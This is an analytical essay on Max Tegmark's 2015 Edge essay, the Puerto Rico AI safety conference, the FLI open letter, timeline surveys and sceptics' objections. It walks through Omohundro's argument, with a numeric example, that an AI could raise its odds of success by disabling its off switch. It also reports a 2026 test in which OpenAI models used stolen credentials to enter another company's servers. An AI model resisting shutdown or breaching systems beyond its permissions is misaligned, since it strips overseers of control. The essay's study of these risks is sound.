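# Max Tegmark's 2015 Edge essay "Let's Get Prepared!" and its case for early AI safety research

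## The essay and the conference it came from

*Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) is an essay of roughly 750 words by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. It argues that research on keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe should begin before anyone has built such AI. Tegmark wrote it in January 2015 for Edge.org, an online magazine of ideas, as one of nearly two hundred answers to the question "What do you think about machines that think?" Earlier that month, he had spent a long weekend with many leading AI researchers at a conference he had helped organise in Puerto Rico. The essay draws heavily on that conference and the open letter that came out of it.

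### Edge's question for 2015

Every January, John Brockman, a literary agent and the publisher of Edge, asked his circle of scientists and writers one question. He had done so since 1998, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Edge Question 02015* (2015), and earlier questions included "What should we be worried about?" His 2015 prompt, which opens Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), began by recalling that philosophers in the 1980s had argued over whether a computer can "really" think or be conscious. Brockman wrote that people were now asking how to deal with AIs, and whether these might pose "existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival) if they reached superintelligence.

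Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book with that title in 2014, and Brockman credited the word to him. Brockman also quoted a recent remark by the physicist Stephen Hawking that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He then asked whether AIs would want civil rights and what kind of government they would choose for us. He told contributors to leave out science fiction and the movies.

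He got 186 responses, totaling about 131,500 words, from people including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the musician Brian Eno. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who also contributed, mentions in his *Edge Essay* (2015) that they wrote without seeing one another's answers.

### Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

Tegmark came to AI from cosmology. In a 2017 interview published as *Transcript* (Davey, 2017), he said that since his teens he had considered the universe and the mind the two greatest mysteries of science, and that his research at MIT had recently shifted from the universe to what he calls the physics of intelligence.

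By 2015 he was also president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* lists its five founders: Tegmark, Skype's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Viktoriya Krakovna of Harvard, Meia Chita-Tegmark of Boston University and Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz. They launched it on 24 May 2014 with a panel discussion in an MIT auditorium. The programme in Tegmark's *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014) covers AI alongside synthetic biology, personal genetics and economic inequality. The founding mission, which Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reprinted in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014), is about "safeguarding life" in general. But Tegmark told his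 interviewer in Davey that people at the first brainstorming meeting, in his house, felt AI deserved the most attention because it might transform the world faster and more drastically than, say, climate change.

A few weeks before the launch, on 1 May 2014, Tegmark co-signed an article in The Independent with two fellow physicists, Hawking and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. In *Stephen Hawking*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) used the film *Transcendence* to warn against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history", but might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They compared humanity to a civilisation that hears from superior aliens due to arrive in a few decades and replies that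 it will leave the lights on. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside four small non-profit institutes, one of which was FLI.

### The Puerto Rico conference

Eight months later FLI held a conference on the subject, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) contains the programme. Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee came from AI, including Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), Tallinn "single handedly funded" the meeting, which had 79 participants.

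To encourage candour, the organisers admitted no journalists and barred anyone from sharing a participant's talk or remarks without that person's permission. They also did not announce the conference until it was over, as the LessWrong post *Slides online from "The Future of AI"* pointed out. As a result, outsiders cannot check Tegmark's later account of the mood at the conference.

The programme had four themes, each with a session of short talks and a panel, and the afternoons left time for small groups to meet on the beach. The first session covered how to gain the economic benefits of AI without badly damaging the labour market. The second covered whether and when human-level AI would arrive, and whether it would come from ordinary engineering or from copying a brain in software. Human-level AI matches people on all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Surveys of experts define it in different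 ways, and the answers vary with the definition. Tegmark's essay uses a strict definition, "human-level ability on all cognitive tasks".

"Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" was the title of the third session, where Bostrom, Tallinn, the computer scientist Bart Selman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk spoke. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, which would leave human intelligence "far behind". An intelligence explosion is this hypothetical process, in which AI designs better AI and ability rises very fast. Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), broke it into four steps in his own Edge answer, which MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* excerpts. A system would have to

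1. run experiments on the world,
2. discover in the results new structure that makes hard reasoning problems tractable,
3. design and build new algorithms and computing mechanisms from what it found,
4. give these new mechanisms the autonomy and resources to repeat the process.

Dietterich knew of no system that had done all this. He thought that only the fourth step was dangerous and that engineers could block it by limiting the resources new systems receive.

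The last session, on law and ethics, covered who should be liable when an autonomous system goes wrong and what rules should bind military and financial systems. The organisers wrote in the programme that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the carmakers would receive 16,000 lawsuits and no thank-you notes. Neither this session nor the one on jobs required belief in superintelligence.

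Participants recalled that agreement came quickly. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that had worked on the dangers of superintelligence for years, arrived expecting to have to defend the idea that such machines pose a serious risk. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he wrote that he instead met "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead", and he called the conference the turning point for the field. Conn (2015) recalled in *2015*, FLI's review of the year, that relatively few AI researchers had thought about safety beforehand and that essentially everyone present had signed the open letter by the end. Both accounts come from organisations with a stake in the story, and the meeting was private and attended by people willing to fly to Puerto Rico to discuss the subject. The accounts are decent evidence that senior researchers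 had become willing to discuss safety with their peers, but weak evidence of what the rest of the field thought.

### The open letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the letter on or about 11 January 2015. FLI's notice, Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015), is dated 11 January, as is CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), which reproduces the full text. FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is now dated 28 October 2015, but that date cannot be right for the letter itself.

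That text is four paragraphs long and mild in tone. The signatories begin with the history of their field, which for twenty years had concentrated on building "intelligent agents", systems that perceive their surroundings and act in them. They then cite recent successes, such as speech recognition and image classification, and describe a cycle in which small improvements become worth large sums of money and so attract more investment. Since the impact of AI is likely to grow, they write, researchers should study how to reap its benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". In the third paragraph they ask for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". For examples they point to the research priorities document, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial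 Artificial Intelligence*. In the fourth paragraph they repeat that such research is important and timely.

"Pitfalls" is the darkest word in it. The words "risk", "danger" and "extinction" do not occur, and neither do "superintelligence" and "human-level". Nor do the signatories ask anyone to stop or slow down; Gizmodo told its readers at the time that they were not calling for a ban. (FLI's call for a pause on the largest training runs came in March 2023, as the institute records in the Future of Life Institute's *Our history*.)

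The letter repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the May 2014 article on the huge benefits to be had once AI magnifies human intelligence. But it mentions eradicating only disease and poverty, while the article also included war. The letter also omits the article's next thought, that AI would be the biggest event in human history and perhaps the last.

This restraint probably helps explain who signed. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, three pioneers of deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress. DeepMind's three founders, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Musk, Hawking and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also signed. CSER counted over 70 signatories on 11 January. A day later, a news report, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), put the number in the hundreds. By the end of the year the Future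 of Life Institute had more than 8,600, and the counter on the letter's page now stands at 11,251. In December 2015 the first ten signatories also published the text in *AI Magazine*, as Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), *Letter to the Editor*. All ten were AI researchers or founders of AI companies, and they did not include Tegmark, the letter's named contact.

Signing the letter committed people to fairly little. Norvig signed it and sat on the organising committee, yet in his Edge answer, which MIRI also excerpts, he objected that Good's argument "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower, when plenty of problems can't be solved by more thinking. CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, a Cambridge blog post from the week of the letter, put human-level AI "decades away, or possibly even centuries" but supported the letter because the work would need that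 time. The list of signatures is therefore strong evidence that leading researchers thought safety research respectable and worth starting in 2015, but weak evidence that they shared the views on superintelligence that Tegmark set out under his own name a few days later.

### What Tegmark wrote

The essay is undated. Tegmark invites readers to look at "our open letter" and wonder how the media could describe it as "apocalyptic" within a day, so he cannot have finished before about 12 January. He most likely wrote the essay between then and 16 January, because newspapers began printing selections of the Edge answers that day.

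Tegmark opens by setting Brockman's question aside, saying that with AI he is less interested in "what we think about it" than in "what we do about it". He explains that researchers from several fields are working through the classic questions at FLI. What happens to people if machines gradually take their jobs? When, if ever, will machines outcompete humans at all intellectual tasks? Will an intelligence explosion follow, and what role, if any, would it leave for us? These are three of the four conference themes, in programme order. He then repeats the letter's request for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and adds that this research "needs to be done right now".

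Tegmark then argues from the history of technology. He writes that people naturally try first to make any new technology work, but that once success is in sight, they should also study its effects on society. After learning to make fire, humans developed fire extinguishers and fire safety codes. He argues that the same care matters more for nuclear energy, synthetic biology and AI, because they are more powerful and "the power of our technology must be matched by our wisdom in using it".

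About a third of the essay, in the middle, is a numbered list. Tegmark complains that "a cacophony of ill-informed views" nearly drowns out the calls for sober research, and he responds to the eight loudest, mostly in a sentence or two each. The first is scaremongering by journalists. The other seven are reasons not to worry: that superhuman machines are impossible; that they won't come in our lifetime; that machines can't control humans; that machines have no goals; that AI isn't intrinsically malevolent (he agrees, but denies that this settles anything); that humans deserve to be replaced; and that people who worry about AI don't understand computers. He cites the conference in two of his answers, giving the attendees' odds on human-level AI in one and reporting that they laughed in the other.

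Tegmark calls all eight red herrings and returns to the research. The problems involve both society and AI, so they need people from many fields, and "because they are hard, we need to start working on them now". This difficulty is his main reason for starting early. His fire extinguisher example supports starting once success is in sight, but if the problems are hard enough, people should start however far off success may be.

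Tegmark ends with the longer history of humans and machines. Humans first built machines that replicated natural forces, then came to see their own bodies as machines, then built machines that outdid their muscles and, at some tasks, their minds. He asks whether we will make ourselves obsolete. He writes that the arrival of machines that truly think will be the most important event in human history, and that whether it is the best or the worst depends on how we prepare. His last line returns to the phrase from the 2014 article: "running unprepared toward the biggest event in human history would be just plain stupid".

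## Why start before the technology exists

Whether running unprepared would be "plain stupid" depends on several claims that Tegmark makes in different parts of the essay and never lines up. In order, they run roughly like this:

1. AI may well reach human level within the lifetime of people alive today.
2. Its effect on humanity could then be extremely good or extremely bad.
3. Which of these happens depends on how well people prepare.
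4. Preparing takes research that is hard and crosses several disciplines, so it will take a long time.
5. So the research should start now.

Tegmark argues for the claim about timing with an appeal to physics and a poll of researchers at the Puerto Rico conference. He gives some support for the claim about stakes, mainly through short comparisons with tigers and ants. He asserts the claims about preparation and the length of the research without arguing for them. He doesn't consider that AI might turn out well with no preparation, or badly despite a lot of it. He calls the research problems "very difficult" but never describes one, though readers who follow his pointer to the open letter can find some in the research priorities document.

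Tegmark's argument from difficulty also skips a step. A hard problem calls for an immediate start only if solving it would take about as long as the time left. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* estimates that many of the safety problems "may take decades to solve", and concludes that it is better to begin now than the night before some programmers switch the machine on. This estimate is still an assertion, but it does address how long the work would take.

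The same FLI page makes the timing claim easier to accept. To support a modest investment in safety research, people need only think the risk is non-negligible, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. This seems right, but insurance is worth buying only if it would pay out after a fire. Likewise, early safety research is worth funding only if it will still be useful once the technology exists. Tegmark's case depends on this premise, but he never states it, and the best objection anyone made in 2015 was aimed at it.

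### Fire and the atomic bomb

Tegmark comes closest to defending the claim that preparation matters when he mentions fire extinguishers and fire codes. Taken literally, the comparison supports waiting, because people mostly learned fire safety by having fires. Nobody could have written a useful building code before people had used fire, and Parliament made Londoners rebuild in brick and stone after the Great Fire of 1666.

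Tegmark argues that trial and error works only while people can survive the errors. If a city burns, its citizens can rebuild it with better rules. With nuclear weapons, engineered organisms or superintelligence, he holds, mistakes would do too much harm for people to rely on learning from them. He only hints at this in the essay, where he writes that getting the social impact of such technologies right "becomes progressively more important". Fire is therefore his contrast case, because trial and error worked for it but stops working once a technology is powerful enough. The argument depends on whether AI's first serious failure would be too large to recover from. If AI fails in many small ways first, engineers can learn from those failures.

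In an interview that Carrier Management carried in July 2015, Tegmark described a race between technology, which keeps getting more powerful, and people's wisdom in managing it, which is growing too. Until then, he said, all the investment had gone into making systems more intelligent. There are two ways to help wisdom win such a race, and in those days FLI wanted only one of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, which Pressenza reprinted, recommends speeding up the wisdom through safety research and leaving the growth of the technology alone. (Tegmark later changed his mind about that.)

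Jaan Tallinn, who had paid for the conference, gave a better historical example than fire in his own Edge piece, *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (2015). He recalled that Manhattan Project physicists wrote a report, LA-602, on whether a nuclear explosion could set off a runaway reaction and burn up the atmosphere. He called it probably the first research on whether a new technology would end humanity. He argued that AI needs at least as much care and is harder to analyse, because people have poor intuitions about non-human minds and because AI is a "meta-technology" that can develop further technologies. He wanted people to set aside "tribal quibbles" and do the research.

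Tallinn places the report six months before the first nuclear test. The document is dated August 1946, a year after the test, but physicists on the project had been calculating the risk since 1942, so his point still holds. They checked for a catastrophe before they could observe one, in a case where nobody could have learned from the mistake. But the example can't show that such a check is possible decades ahead. Nobody in 2015 had a design for human-level AI, whereas the physicists had a particular device in mind and knew a good deal about the reactions involved, so they could ask a precise question and compute an answer.

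### Within a lifetime?

Tegmark admits that nobody knows the probability of human-level AI "during our lifetime", but reports that most of the AI researchers at the conference put it above 50%. The Future of Life Institute later published two partial results from this poll. In one, the median answer for when human-level AI would be at least 50% likely was 2045, and some researchers guessed hundreds of years or more. In the other, published in Pressenza, most of them guessed a date before 2060. Both fit the essay, since Tegmark, born in 1967, would turn 78 in 2045. But neither text gives the exact question, the number of replies or the definition of human-level AI, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers had Tegmark's strict standard in mind.

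One would also expect this group to guess early, given who was in it. *The Future of AI* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's booklet of biographies, lists economists, a law professor, a hedge fund partner and several people who studied the dangers of AI for a living, so at most a few dozen of the 79 participants can have been AI researchers. Some of those had staked their careers on general AI, such as Shane Legg of DeepMind, who had written a doctorate on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. Neither Rodney Brooks nor Andrew Ng, two of the best-known doubters, is in the institute's group photograph.

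Its median was ordinary for the time. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, covers seven surveys whose median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI fall between 2035 and 2050. The philosopher Vincent Müller ran the best known of these with Bostrom in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives its combined medians: a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The poll defined human-level AI as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is an easier standard to meet than Tegmark's.

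This survey also had selection problems. Only 31% of those asked replied. Two of the four groups were drawn from conferences on general AI and the philosophy of AI, and Müller had organised the philosophy conference himself (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The 100 most-cited authors in the field, who were not chosen for their interest in the subject, gave the same three dates as the whole sample, but only 29% of them replied.

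A year after Tegmark's essay, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading conferences in 2015 and got 352 replies. The invitation didn't mention the subject, so as not to attract people with strong views, and respondents looked similar to non-respondents in seniority, citations and country. Taken together, the respondents gave a 50% chance that within 45 years, or by about 2061, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is within the lifetime of a young researcher.

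The answers also varied widely with the wording of the question and where respondents had studied. The 50% date for machines being able to do every task was 45 years away, but it moved to 122 years when Grace and colleagues asked the nearly identical question of when machines could fully automate every occupation. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to be able to do all tasks in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. The surveys therefore don't provide a settled forecast, but they do support the weaker claim Tegmark draws from his poll, that it would be foolish to dismiss the possibility as science fiction. In the 2016 survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks and only 12% wanted less, even though their median estimate for the probability of an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%.

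### Engines, warp drives and S-curves

Brooks (2015), a roboticist who had run MIT's AI laboratory, thought that experts were making a basic mistake. *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* argues that a machine can do a task well without having the general competence of a person who does it well. A chess program can beat every human but can't explain why a move is good or teach anyone the game. An image program of 2014 could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it could only roughly locate the baby in the picture, and a collage of baby parts might fool it. Brooks wrote that inferring from such results that machines will soon take over is like seeing more efficient car engines and concluding that warp drives are "just around the corner".

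The MIT physicist Neil Gershenfeld objected to the extrapolation itself. In *Yes, But* (2015), he wrote that new technologies grow exponentially at first, but that people notice only when the numbers get large. At about that point, growth meets its limits and the curve bends into an S. The extreme hopes and fears then disappear. He thought AI had reached that stage.

Neither objection does much damage to the case for starting. Gershenfeld himself wrote that asking whether machines are dangerous "is prudent, as it is for any technology". Brooks conceded that "we really have no idea how hard it will be" to give deep learning the abilities it lacked, or how long that would take. He also pointed out that many researchers had been sure that backpropagation, the learning algorithm behind deep learning, had no future, and had been wrong. It is hard to get from there to his conclusion that fears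 of runaway AI are "not even remotely well grounded". If nobody knows how long it will take, nobody knows that it will take long. FLI's page on myths makes the same point with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction. (It also quotes the founders of AI, who in 1956 expected significant progress from ten men in two months.)

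Events since 2015 have supported Tegmark more than his critics on this point. Growth didn't level off that year, and current models can explain a chess move and point to the baby in the photograph. The April 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that by 2023, AI researchers' median estimate for when machines would have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task had moved to 2047, about 14 years earlier than in the 2016 survey. It also covers a 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. A quarter of them put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

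On 20 November 2026, 14 years before that deadline, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the list. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls frontier AI "superhuman" at finding solutions to open mathematical problems, and recalls that a few years earlier people mocked such models because they couldn't multiply reliably. This is far beyond labelling photographs, but mathematics is only one kind of cognitive task, and Brooks's warning about generalising from one performance still applies.

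The most striking recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly a system so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. (In 2016, the median estimates for automating the job of AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied.)

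Lifland and colleagues were responding to an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under their own models, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%. They then extrapolated several trends, such as the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated, and most of the results fell between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

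This is the sort of reasoning that Gershenfeld distrusted, and the group's record justifies some caution. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. In August 2026, the group's most bullish member gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Others have changed their forecasts too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who attended the Puerto Rico conference as a graduate student, now thinks an AI takeover could come within 6 to 12 months, but also that many sceptics remain. I would put little weight on any particular year, but Tegmark's premise doesn't depend on one. Even if these forecasts are two decades too early, human-level AI would still arrive within the lifetime of most people who read his essay when it came out.

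### Overpopulation on Mars

Starting safety research later makes it more likely that AI arrives before the research is done. Suppose the research needs 15 years, a figure chosen only for illustration. If it starts in 2015, it finishes in 2030. The Müller-Bostrom medians rise from a 10% chance of AI by 2022 to 50% by 2040, and a straight line between them puts the chance by 2030 at 10 + 40 × 8/18, or about 28%. If the research starts in 2025, it finishes in 2040, and the chance is 50%. The ten-year delay adds 22 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared, which is not the same as the chance of a disaster.

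The calculation assumes that a year of research in 2015 is worth as much as a year in 2025. Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was by then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, disagreed. He compared preventing AI from turning evil to combating overpopulation on Mars, which might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, once people have colonised the planet, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". The interview, which Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) listed on 27 February, survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He made the comparison again at a conference a year later, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

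Ng's remark was partly a claim that AI is far off, which is how people usually quote it, but he also said "I don't know how to productively work on that". He pointed out that translation programs had read far more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated worse, so human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas". If he was right, anyone who studied the safety of 2015's systems would be studying the wrong systems. According to a commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun took the milder position that people should talk about the issue but not act yet.

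Another commenter in that discussion replied that Ng's comparison was unfair, because work on Martian overpopulation is absurd until several other things have happened. The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether AI safety in 2015 was in the same position. The Future of Life Institute replied that Ng does care about safety but puts short-term problems first because he has longer timelines. This explains his priorities better than it answers his doubt about productivity. The practical disagreement was small. In a passage that the Future of Life Institute (2015) republished that May, the blogger Scott Alexander joked that sceptics and believers wanted the same two things, a couple of bright people starting on preliminary work and nobody panicking, but listed them in a different order.

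The illustration can account for Ng's doubt. If each year of work before 2025 is worth only half a year of later work, because researchers don't yet know what they are dealing with, the first decade yields five years' worth of results and the research finishes in 2035. The last column repeats the calculation with the later dates from the 2016 survey, 10% by 2025 and 50% by 2061.

| Start | Value of work before 2025 | Finish | AI arrives first (Müller-Bostrom) | AI arrives first (2016 survey) |
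|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Full | 2030 | 28% | 16% |
| 2015 | Half | 2035 | 39% | 21% |
| 2025 | No work done | 2040 | 50% | 27% |

Starting early removes a good part of the risk even if early work has only half its full value. If early work has no value, starting early doesn't reduce the risk, and Ng is right. The value surely varied with the kind of work. Nobody in 2015 could have studied the particular faults of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, because it dates from 2017. But any capable machine raises the questions of how to verify that it does what its designers intended and how to keep control of it if it doesn't. A field also needs years to train people, whichever machines they end up working on.

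## The eight views that Tegmark rejects

None of the eight views on Tegmark's list is about Ng's question of whether worrying early would do any good. Tegmark writes that these views "permeate the blogosphere" and names nobody who holds them, which makes them easy to dismiss in a sentence each. But several contributors to the same Edge collection argued at length for versions of them, so readers can test his replies against their arguments. Both the surveys and events since 2015 support his reply to the third view, "It won't happen in our lifetime".

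### Scaremongering

Tegmark first complains about journalists who seem unable to write about AI without a picture of a robot holding a gun. He quotes the phrases "apocalyptic" and "warning of a robot uprising" from coverage of the open letter, and neither fits such a mild text. But he chose examples of bad coverage, and some of the coverage was fine. Gizmodo's headline, "Letter of Warning About AI Risks", was stronger than the letter but didn't suggest a robot uprising. Another news report's headline that week, "Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus", was accurate.

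Tegmark is right that the press misdescribed the letter, but journalists also had some excuse for their alarm, since Hawking signed it soon after his remark about the end of the human race, and Tegmark's own essay ends on a similar note. The alarm came up again later in 2015, when *Scientific American* printed Pogue's interview with him, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*. In it, Tegmark says that the things people worry about don't exist and might not for 20, 50 or 100 years.

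### "It's impossible"

Tegmark, a physicist, replies that his brain consists of quarks and electrons arranged to act as a powerful computer, and that no law of physics forbids more intelligent arrangements. This is a good answer to the claim that superhuman AI is impossible, but it doesn't show that such AI will arrive soon, since physics also permits things nobody is about to build, such as a bridge across the Atlantic.

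The Yale computer scientist David Gelernter (2015) considers thinking machines impossible. In *Why Can't "Being" Be Computed?*, he argues that computers produce only information, so they can't produce physical states. Being french fried is a physical state of a potato, and happiness is a physical state of a person. He also argues that a mind needs the whole range from concentrated thinking to feeling, so a computer that can't feel can't really think. The psychologist Arnold Trehub (2015) reaches the same conclusion in *Machines (Humanly Constructed Artifacts) Cannot Think*, arguing that a machine lacks a point of view and that people supply the meaning of its output.

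Even if they are both right, the case for safety research stands, because it depends only on what machines can do. Gelernter's argument is about whether machines have minds, and he allows that computers can imitate important parts of thinking and can direct other machines that act on the world. A system that feels nothing could still mismanage a power grid or write an effective computer virus.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's objection is harder to answer, because he accepts Tegmark's physics. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, agrees that a machine could in principle exceed the human mind, but doubts that anyone will ever have enough economic reason to build one. He argues that inventing the car didn't require duplicating the horse, and that a device that predicts epidemics doesn't need to attract a mate. Tegmark's remark about quarks doesn't address this objection,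 but later events have gone against it. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, ChatGPT's launch in 2022 turned OpenAI into a company worth roughly $730 billion. Investors have paid a great deal for a machine that can do most office work, though not for one with human desires such as wanting a mate.

### "Machines can't control humans"

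People control tigers by being smarter, not stronger. Tegmark argues that people might therefore lose control if they stop being the smartest beings on the planet.

Norvig's objection to treating intelligence as a single superpower applies here. Norvig (2015) writes in *Ask Not Can Machines Think* that he spent an hour reading news about the Middle East and thinking, but did not find a solution. He is "pretty sure" that a machine thinking a thousand times faster would also have failed. He adds that computer scientists have proved that some problems need more computing power than anyone will ever have, however clever the solver.

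All this is true, but people control tigers without having solved the conflicts in the Middle East. To control people, a machine would only need to be better than them at the things that bring control, such as making money, persuading others and breaking into computers. Intelligence usually helps with these.

Steve Omohundro, another contributor, thought mathematics could protect people even here. In *2014—A Turning Point in AI And Robotics*, Omohundro (2015) points out that a quantum computer as large as the universe could not have found a hard 500-bit cryptographic key in the time since the Big Bang. He concludes that people could build computer systems secure against any AI, though he calls the existing ones "woefully inadequate". Systems still had holes eleven years later, and a key that nobody can guess doesn't protect a system if somebody can steal it. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke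 free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models used stolen credentials to get into another company's servers during a test in July 2026.

Tegmark's tiger comparison has a weakness that Norvig didn't mention. An unarmed person who meets a tiger usually loses, and humans took many generations to get the upper hand through weapons, fences and cooperation. Tigers had no say in how humans turned out, whereas people have a say in what an AI is trained to do and what it is connected to. The comparison therefore can't show that control will pass to machines. But Tegmark says only that it "might", and the comparison is enough to refute the claim that it can't.

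Despite his tone, Norvig also concedes that nobody knows how to build large, complex AI systems safely, and that a system given the wrong description of what people want will produce the wrong results. But he thinks this is true of all complex systems. His example is the US Constitution, whose framers allowed slavery; over 600,000 people died in correcting that error. This example seems a strong reason to check the specification beforehand.

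### "Machines don't have goals"

Tegmark replies that programmers give many AI systems goals and build them to achieve those goals as effectively as possible. This is clearly true of a chess program, but the people who denied that machines have goals meant a different kind of goal.

Roger Schank, who spent his career trying to get computers to understand stories, argues that computers have no needs of their own. In *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, Schank (2015) imagines a household robot and tells readers not to worry about it forming a union with other robots. Human servants can be annoying, he says, because they do have needs. In *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers*, the engineer Bart Kosko (2015) argues that learning systems do vast numbers of additions and multiplications, so they are unlikely to "wake up one day and take over the world". Oren Etzioni of the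 Allen Institute for AI had made a similar point a month earlier, in an article that the University of Washington's computer science department quoted in UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He thought people who feared AI were confusing intelligence with autonomy, and that an AI would no more pursue its own purposes than a calculator would start making its own calculations.

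Kosko's argument would wrongly imply that people don't want things, since no single brain cell does anything that looks like wanting. Schank and Etzioni have a better case. Tegmark's one-sentence reply doesn't answer it, because a goal that a programmer typed in is not the machine's own purpose.

Omohundro argues that a system with almost any goal will do better at it if it avoids being turned off, gets more computing power, copies itself and acquires money. Nobody has to program these subgoals, since they follow from the original goal. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it can finish. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it disables the switch, the chance rises to 90%. The gain is the same whether the task is curing a disease or sorting invoices, and the machine doesn't have to fear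 death or become conscious.

This works only if the system can predict that someone may switch it off, can do something about it, and has nothing in its goal that counts against doing so. A calculator meets none of these conditions, and neither did the image classifiers of 2015. Schank and Etzioni were right about the machines they knew, but they were wrong to generalize to all machines, because the answer depends on how much planning and freedom of action designers build in.

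### "AI isn't intrinsically malevolent"

Tegmark accepts that AI isn't intrinsically malevolent, but argues that its goals could still conflict with ours. People don't hate ants, but if they want to build a hydroelectric dam where there is an anthill, "too bad for the ants".

Pinker agrees with Omohundro that goals are separate from intelligence, but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks that people who fear AI are projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto it. He argues that evolution gave some primates a taste for domination, which engineers have no reason to copy. He asks why an intelligent system would want to disable its safeguards. One answer is that a system is less likely to achieve its goal if it is switched off, so it could have a reason to disable its off switch without any desire to dominate.

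But Pinker has a second argument, and it is the one that Tegmark needed to meet. He finds it "bizarre" to suppose that roboticists won't build in safeguards as they go along, with the same common sense that went into table saws and space heaters. Since AI advances slowly, they will have plenty of time to learn from each version. The anthill comparison leaves this out, because nobody designed human beings to look after ants. (Pinker also says that the scenario is closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug before the date arrived, so Tegmark could happily have accepted the comparison.)

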